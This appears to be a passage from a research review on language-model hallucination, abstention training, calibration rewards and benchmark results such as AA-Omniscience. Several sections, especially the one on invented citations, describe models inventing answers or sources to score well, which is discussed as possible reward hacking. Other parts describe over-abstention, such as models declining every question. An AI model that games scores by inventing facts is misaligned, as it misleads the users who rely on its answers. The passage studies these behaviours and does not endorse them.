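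Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, reversed most of this. The share of unanswerable word problems that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B declined rose from 1% to 81%. On unanswerable factual questions, such as "Where do all the aliens live?", it rose from 1% to 94%, although the training contained only maths. Accuracy on ordinary maths tests mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, and by up to 10 on one small test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

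These results concern a narrower skill than the one most users need. Shi, Zhao and Song rewarded abstention only when the question had no answer. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" earned nothing, the same as an error, even if the model could not solve it. The models therefore learned to detect missing information in a question rather than gaps in their own knowledge. Interpreting the 94% also requires knowing what share of *answerable* factual questions the model now declines, but the tests of answerable questions covered only maths.

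*Abstain-R1* (2026) shows the difference between the two skills. Its reward gives up to 1 point for declining an unanswerable question and explaining what is missing, and 0.3 for only saying "I don't know". On an answerable question, it deducts a point for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer. This is meant to discourage needless refusals, but a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday will score higher by inventing one than by admitting it doesn't know.

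Training a model on one subject can also make it invent more in another. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites two such findings. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even when the training used only school maths and no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two pairs of models on 20 data sets and found that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average.

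Ravikumar attributes both to rewards that never favour declining to answer, which is probably part of the explanation. But Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they used the prompt to turn on step-by-step reasoning, without changing the reward. Longer reasoning may make a model more likely to settle on an answer instead of declining.

### How large should the penalty be?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They gave +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $r$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$.

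| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

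The thresholds explain much of the pattern. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, even a blind guess among four options scored as well on average as abstaining, and both models stopped abstaining. At 0.3, Granite, which was right less than half the time, abstained on everything. Qwen kept answering, but its right answers fell by 17.4 points while its errors fell by 17. That is a large loss, though abstaining at random would have lost about 2.4 right answers for each error avoided. At 0, Qwen had fewer right answers than before training and almost the same number of errors. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

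Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found a better trade-off between errors and right answers on harder material. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths with different error penalties and tested it on 2,538 problems. Without a penalty, the model got about 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced errors to 6.25% and left 87.6% right, so the model made about five fewer errors for each right answer lost. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, it lost about seven right answers for each error avoided.

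A heavy penalty can also stop a model from answering at all. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this on logic puzzles at a penalty of 20, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict roughly where it happens. If $p$ is a model's accuracy before training and it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, abstaining becomes the better policy once the penalty exceeds

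$$L^*=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70.1% of its answers to school maths problems right, so the predicted limit, $L^*$, is about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both training runs answering at most a fifth of the problems. With a penalty of about 3, just above the limit, it kept answering, presumably because its accuracy was still rising. A model that could identify the easy problems should have kept answering them even with a penalty of about 9.

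The order of events in training matters too. *KARL* describes an "abstention trap". Early on, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions, so abstaining always scores best and the model learns to abstain before it has found any right answers. The trap can sometimes be reversed, though *KARL* calls it irreversible. In the logic puzzles of Mohamadi and colleagues, a model trained with a penalty of 10 at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. In a different logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov kept a model attempting the riskier answer by starting with a generous reward and tightening it later.

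The opposite failure occurs when a model never abstains during training. Granite abstained on 0.03% of open-ended maths problems before training, and Jha and colleagues found that it never abstained after reinforcement learning alone, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Adding supervised training on examples that included "I don't know" before the reinforcement learning raised abstention to 39%, with 35% right and 26% wrong. Jha and colleagues describe this as halving the original model's errors with a loss of about 10 points in accuracy. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, right answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers by 8.

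Open rubrics require a single model that adjusts well to whatever penalty the user states, but none of these studies has produced one. When Mohamadi and colleagues put a randomly chosen penalty in each training prompt, the model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, left abstention out of the reward. Their model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

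$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports a confidence of $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence accurately. Not every scoring rule for confidence has this property. With a logarithmic rule in place of the squared term, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and is reported with 30% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.31. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gets 0.

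The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with binary reward, while the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. After binary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). With the new reward, the AUROC was 0.69.

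So better calibration barely reduced accuracy, but 38% of the answers were still wrong. To reduce the errors that users see, a developer has to add a confidence cutoff and accept that the model will answer fewer questions. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a method of this kind on maths with their own, which trains abstention directly. Theirs scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty.

### New subjects, longer answers and larger models

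Caution learned from rewards carries over to new subjects better than caution learned by imitation. Wei, Yang and colleagues used rewards to train Llama only on CRAG, but its errors also fell on other tests. With retrieval, its error rate fell from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. On school maths, its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and it got slightly more problems right. They also fine-tuned a copy to imitate "I don't know" answers to questions it had got wrong 256 times in a row. That copy abstained on 91.3% of the same maths problems and got 2.4% right.

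The benefit of the confidence reward carried over less completely to unfamiliar test sets. On six of them, Damani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.21, seven times the error on the training task. That was still lower than the original model's 0.40, which binary training had raised to 0.46.

Long answers are a bigger gap in the evidence, because all these rewards give a single score to a short final answer. If a biography makes twenty claims and three are invented, no single score is right for it, and abstaining on the whole text would lose the other seventeen. Each claim would have to be scored separately, and the model could then also raise its score by writing less.

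The models trained with altered rewards had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are generally thought to have. There is some reason to expect larger models to do better, since models that are good at judging their own answers withhold fewer correct ones. Qwen kept answering under rewards that made Granite stop, but two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend. On the other hand, more of a frontier model's errors may be false associations, which are harder to train away.

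### Incentives in the prompt

Outsiders can change the incentives of commercial models only through prompts. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. They also asked for a confidence score and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt, and the model itself is unchanged.

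On PopQA, a test with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally got about 45% of the questions right and 52% wrong. With the full prompt, it got 36% right and 20% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Zong and colleagues then made the model guess wherever it had abstained, and found that abstaining had prevented 64% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right answers it would otherwise have given.

Only telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked less well. GPT-5 mini then withheld more than half of its right answers, and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Credit for abstaining had the largest effect of any part of the fuller prompt, and asking for a confidence score kept the model from refusing every question.

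This supports a modest version of the incentive account. GPT-5 mini could already avoid most of those errors but didn't by default. It still answered too often under the stated scoring, since answering improved the expected score only above 70% confidence and about 65% of its answers were right. For GPT-5 mini, a plain cutoff on stated confidence also did slightly better than the full prompt at the same coverage.

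Mohamadi and colleagues found a much weaker response when they told 11 frontier models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time on maths, medical and science questions, and Wang and colleagues found much the same in their test of stated penalties. The weaker response could be because Mohamadi's prompts gave no credit for abstaining, or because models may be more inclined to answer exam-style questions than obscure trivia.

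### Invented citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to determine whether models invent citations because they can't produce real ones or because training rewards invention. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a judge who doesn't check it, so training on such judgments could encourage invention. Naboulsi registered the predictions publicly before querying any model.

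The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited works, and a third for works that don't exist. Twelve open models answered every question under four prompts. They came from three families, each with a base model and models from three later stages of post-training. A program and then a language model with web search checked the resulting 40,840 citations. Naboulsi later added three models.

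| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises invention most on obscure but real works | Failed: it rose steeply on all three kinds of question |
| Asking for citations raises invention more in post-trained models than in base models | Held: a difference of 47.8 points with 12 models and 41.5 with 15 |
| The same pattern appears in closed commercial models | Untested |
| A probe of a 70-billion-parameter model's activations can detect invented citations | Untested at that size; in an 8-billion-parameter model, a general truth probe failed (AUROC 0.43), but one trained on citations reached 0.89 |
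| A judge that sees only surface features prefers post-trained answers | Held: it preferred them 86% of the time, almost entirely because they contained more citations |

The effect of the prompt is the strongest result. Asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented source from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised it much less, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. In the original three base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they stopped citing sources. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the post-trained models, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

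An incentive could produce this pattern, but so could post-trained models' better ability to follow instructions. A model that supplies two sources on request without being able to check them will invent some. Most of the rise across training stages had also occurred by the end of supervised training, which fits poorly with an explanation based on reinforcement learning. However, the example answers in supervised training may have taught the models to supply sources every time.

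The failed prediction was meant to separate the two accounts. Naboulsi reasoned that a model that invents because it can't recall a source should respond to obscure and nonexistent works in the same way, while a model trained to invent should respond to them differently. On obscure works, the estimated rate of invention rose from 5% in base models to 57% at the final stage, but the rise was no steeper than for famous works. With 12 models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

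This probably doesn't count against the incentive account, because a model that has never seen an obscure paper can't distinguish it from one that doesn't exist. A reward for guessing would encourage invention in both cases. The absolute rates are also uncertain, since the checking model's standards shifted during the study. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the citations it had labeled as invented were real.

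Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed a reward. The missing experiment would train two copies of a model, rewarding one for including sources and the other only for including sources that exist.

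## Whether reliability lags capability, and which view predicts it

The training experiments show that rewards change how readily small models guess, but most of the evidence on large commercial models comes from test scores. Capability here means the best a model can do, such as its accuracy on hard questions, and reliability means how rarely its definite answers are wrong. Reliability could lag in level, if a strong model still gives many wrong answers, or in trend, if each new model can answer more questions correctly than the last but guesses just as readily on those it can't.

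### What each view predicts

The computability theorems imply nothing about how often a model fails, so no measured error rate, or trend in error rates, can count for or against them.

The singleton bound does concern an error rate, but only that of a base model. Such a model should stay less reliable on obscure subjects than its performance on familiar ones suggests. More training data narrows this gap if it repeats facts that used to be rare, but not if it mostly adds new rare facts. Letting the model look facts up narrows the gap more directly. An assistant that can abstain need not make errors when it lacks facts, though the missing facts still limit its accuracy.

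The coverage theorems predict that a given model can usually avoid more errors only by giving up some right answers, but they don't determine how many a developer will sacrifice. Guo and Li's memory result implies that this trade-off should become less severe as a network devotes more capacity to facts.

If the incentive view is right, models should keep guessing as long as the scores developers care about don't penalize errors, and guess less once they do. Developers who care about errors to different degrees should also produce models that differ widely in how often they guess, even if the models have about the same knowledge.

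The structural view of Ackermann and Emanuilov predicts a minimum hallucination rate that no reward can remove. An easier prediction to test is that a model that abstains more often should lose right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best public data for comparing these predictions come from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson and colleagues used a language model to write its original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. Models answer without tools, so the test shows little about how an assistant with a search engine would do.

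The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis reports the conditional hallucination rate separately.

The test changed twice in 2026, which complicates comparisons over time. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began using a newer OpenAI model for grading. In October the firm released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it. The conditional rate should have changed less than accuracy, because it excludes questions that a model answers correctly, so removing them lowers only accuracy.

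Memorized test questions don't seem to distort the results much. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, compares 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The correlation is 0.991, and the average difference is 0.2 points.

### The late-2026 scores

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports conditional rates for October 2026 of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

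These rates are hard to interpret without accuracy figures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy and net score, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its conditional rate was 57%, because those wrong answers made up 12 of the 21 percentage points it did not get right.

For the other models, the ranking gives limits. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so no other model scores above 64. If $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the conditional rate, the net score is $A-H(1-A)$, and therefore

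$$A \;\leq\; \frac{0.64+H}{1+H}.$$

| Model and reasoning effort | Conditional rate | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | at most 77% | at least 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 57% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | at most 76% | at least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | at most 68% | 4–11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most 65% | 1–4% |

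The upper limits for the two Gemini models follow from the definition, because a model's wrong answers can't make up a larger share of all questions than of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

A press report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), gives a different figure for Carbon without stating the level of reasoning effort. The 4.2% probably comes from the medium-effort result, which the results page lists as 4%. The 11% is for high effort. The report also says the model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time", but the rate is a percentage of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Voss groups Carbon with models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

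Carbon therefore had a higher conditional rate when it reasoned longer. Earlier models show the same pattern. On the first version of the test, moving GPT-5.2 from medium to its highest effort raised its right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 7. A model that reasons longer may find more answers that look good enough to give, and some of those are wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, with a conditional rate of 76% without reasoning and 61% with it.

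A low rate also doesn't imply that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%, though it is a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models.

Which leading model is most reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With one point off per error, Fable 5.2 comes first. With nine points off, it would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon at medium effort would score at least 24, even if it got only 45% of the questions right. The coverage theorems describe this trade-off, and the two companies have chosen very different points on it.

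### Successive models from the same developers

A March 2026 copy of the results from Jackson and colleagues' test gives accuracy and conditional rates for more than 200 models and settings. The table tracks models from three developers. Its last two columns can be calculated from the first two, ignoring partly correct answers. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a later copy by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Error rate | Share of definite answers that are right |
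|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 87% | 66% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 91% | 40% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 71% |
| OpenAI o3 | 38% | 87% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 82% | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 51% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 (highest) | 44% | 80% | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 61% |
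| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 39% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 29% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (maximum) | 40% | 46% | 28% | 59% |

All three developers' models became more reliable over the series, but OpenAI's and Google's early gains came almost entirely from higher accuracy. Between o3 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and the error rate fell by 17, but the conditional rate hardly changed, so when GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it was about as likely as o3 to give a wrong answer rather than abstain. In this sense reliability lagged capability, as the incentive view predicts for models that developers judge by accuracy.

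GPT-5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.1, but the share it answered incorrectly was also about 13 percentage points higher, so the more capable successor was less reliable. The difference in reasoning effort accounts for part of this.

By contrast, accuracy fell by less than one point between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the error rate fell from 40% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave definite answers to about a fifth fewer questions. If the additional abstentions had been random, accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points.

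This is strong evidence against the structural view, which predicts a proportional loss of right answers. It isn't conclusive, because Gemini 3.1 Pro may have known more than Gemini 3 Pro, and the extra knowledge may have made up for right answers it withheld. But the gains would have had to match the losses almost exactly. The later scores are also evidence against the structural view. If Carbon at medium effort got at least 45% of the questions right and at most 2.3% wrong, about 95% of its definite answers were right, compared with 58% for Gemini 3 Pro on an easier set of questions.

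The conditional rate of Google's best models on AA-Omniscience fell from 91% to 4%, so any floor on this kind of question must be low. The drop is also larger than the figures for Llama-3-8B suggested. Training could remove at most about three quarters of that model's errors, because it had trouble refusing false associations. One reason for the difference may be that a specialized question about law or engineering is less likely than one about a celebrity to have a familiar wrong answer. AA-Omniscience may therefore make abstention look easier than it is on everyday subjects.

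### Equal knowledge, unequal guessing

In the March results, two small models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, each answered about 17% of the questions correctly. But Claude answered 22% incorrectly, and GPT-4.1 mini 68%. The incentive view predicts differences this large between models with the same level of knowledge. Computability theorems and singleton rates don't explain the gap, because they don't distinguish between the two companies.

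The ranking of developers has changed too. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to their accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the same period, had one of the highest conditional hallucination rates among leading models. A year later, Google had the lowest rates and Anthropic had the highest accuracy, a reversal that a fixed property of language models couldn't produce.

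Size, by contrast, explains accuracy better than it explains guessing. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which form one family, show this. The version with 0.6 billion parameters got 6% of the questions right when it reasoned, and the one with 235 billion got 18%, which fits the memory argument. Their conditional rates were 92% and 77%, so the larger model still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

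The two measures diverged among the leading models. The highest accuracy rose from 39% at launch, when two models tied, to 79% by late 2026, on a harder version of the test. The two launch leaders had error rates of 39% and 49%, while the late-2026 leader's was 12%. But the later model's conditional rate was 57%, only slightly below the 64% of Grok 4, one of the launch leaders.

### Search and longer tasks

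Recall without tools is an artificial task, and the statistical view predicts that search will help. HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests this in multi-turn conversations. Its 950 starting questions concern legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The models must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge retrieves and reads the sources.

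The best system in their tests, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate isn't comparable to the one in AA-Omniscience because the denominators differ, and much stronger models have come out since. Models with search often cited a real source that didn't support the claim, so lookup removes one cause of false answers but not all of them. The singleton argument doesn't cover these errors, because the necessary information was available and may have been in the very page the model cited. They are closer to faithfulness hallucinations, which Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason to expect.

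Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can be unreliable in further ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also from February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes, fails predictably and avoids severe mistakes. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

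This is the most direct evidence that reliability lags capability, but much of it isn't about hallucination. An agent that completes a task on Monday and fails the same task on Tuesday may not have stated anything false. None of the theorems predicts this kind of inconsistency.

The incentive argument extends more naturally to reliability across repeated attempts. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20. Both have an average success rate of 80%. If a task counts only when all five attempts succeed, the first agent scores $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and the second still scores 80%. A developer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer the second agent, even though a user could learn which tasks to give it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*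 lists one test that uses the stricter rule, a set of 80 data analysis tasks. Most of the other tests it lists score the average attempt.

### Errors now cost some points

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. By March 2026, AA-Omniscience was part of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models. In June, accuracy on the test made up 8% of the Index, and the conditional rate, scored so that lower is better, made up 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 of the Index raised these weights to 10% and 5% in the autumn.

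The Index therefore contains a real penalty for guessing on this test. Suppose a model is considering one more question, on which its chance of being right is $p$. Its contribution to the Index is $10A+5(1-H)$, and answering raises this total when

$$p \;>\; \frac{1}{3-2A-H}.$$

If a model's accuracy and conditional rate are both 50%, the threshold is 67%, the same as under a penalty of two points per error.

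The Index can lower a very accurate model's score when it answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its conditional rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20. The first change would add 0.10 points to its score and the second would subtract 0.14, so the model would score higher by abstaining, even when its answer was certain to be right. Penalizing the plain error rate would avoid this.

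Abstaining adds little to the overall score, but it can change the ranking. At a weight of 5%, lowering the conditional rate from 50% to 4% adds 2.3 points. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most of its gain came from other improvements, although Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names lower hallucination as one of the two main causes. The leading models are only a point apart in that report, with Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 52.

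Some tests of longer work also penalize invention. In the firm's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A model therefore does better to leave out an uncertain detail that the task doesn't require. But if the task does require the detail, omitting it also scores zero, so inventing it still gives the model a better chance of credit. Other parts of the Index, including a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam that counts for 10%, still give wrong answers and abstentions the same score.

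Developers have also begun to publish error figures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a hallucination rate, which Fortune (2026) found had changed. Archived copies from launch day first showed 4.2% (unrelated to the 4.2% for Carbon) and later 2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. A figure that a company calculates and revises itself is weak evidence of reliability, but its inclusion in a launch post suggests that OpenAI expects customers to care about it.

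### Did guessing fall afterwards?

Google's conditional rate fell from 91% to 50% and then to 4% within a year of AA-Omniscience's release. The lowest rate for an xAI model fell from 25% in March 2026 to 17% in the spring, when Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 as the most cautious model on the test. OpenAI's rate fell later, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the error rate must have fallen by almost half or more. Anthropic's leading models have stayed between about 50% and 60%.

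The timing fits the incentive view only loosely. All four companies faced the same Index, but their responses ranged from a near-total change to almost none. If the benchmark had determined their behaviour, they would have changed by similar amounts. More plausibly, the Index made caution somewhat more rewarding, and each company decided how much caution it wanted.

The falls have other possible explanations. Business customers may have complained about false answers, or developers may have found better ways to train a model to recognize its own ignorance, regardless of what leaderboards reward. Courts can also make errors expensive. Voss reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. Such liability would also be an incentive, but one unrelated to how benchmarks score answers.

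Developers may instead have trained their models for the test. Results on the public and private questions agree, so the models probably didn't memorize answers. But a model could have learned to abstain on short exam-style questions about specialized facts and still invent details in a long report. Scores from a test in another format would help settle this if they covered the same pairs of models before and after the fall. OpenAI's own rate is a partial check. It also fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in both versions of the figures, though OpenAI chose the test.

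### From persistent errors to slower progress

Some sceptics argue that because language models still hallucinate after years of work, AI progress will be slow, or will stop before systems can work unattended. The argument is strongest for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a system with 99% accuracy per step completes the task in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% accuracy, it succeeds in about 90%. A persistent error rate that looks small on single questions could therefore make agents too unreliable for much work.

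The argument predicts slow progress only if the error rate has a floor that better training can't lower. Only the structural view supplies one. The computability theorems allow the error rate per step to be arbitrarily small. The singleton bound applies to what a base model memorizes, and an agent can look up most of the facts it needs. The coverage theorems allow a system to stop and ask when it is unsure, though it then finishes less on its own. If the incentive view is right, persistence up to 2025 is a poor guide to the following years, because developers had barely begun to reward anything else. The falls in error rates at Google and OpenAI are evidence against a high floor, at least for questions with short answers.

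The argument also depends on errors remaining at the end of the task. In programming and in much of mathematics, a test or a proof checker can catch a false step and the system can try again, so a caught error takes extra time and computing power but doesn't ruin the result. OpenAI's models improved quickly on checkable work while they were still guessing freely. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its conditional rate of 92%, solved 40% of the difficult, automatically checked tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and GPT-6 Astra solved 59%.

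A narrower version of the sceptics' argument doesn't depend on the structural view. When an answer is hard to check, as with a legal opinion or a summary of unfamiliar research, people can delegate only as much as the model's reliability allows. Use can then lag behind capability for as long as developers prefer higher accuracy to fewer errors, or models misread the sources they cite. That would delay some of the economic effects of AI, by different amounts in different occupations, but it is no reason to expect the models themselves to improve more slowly.
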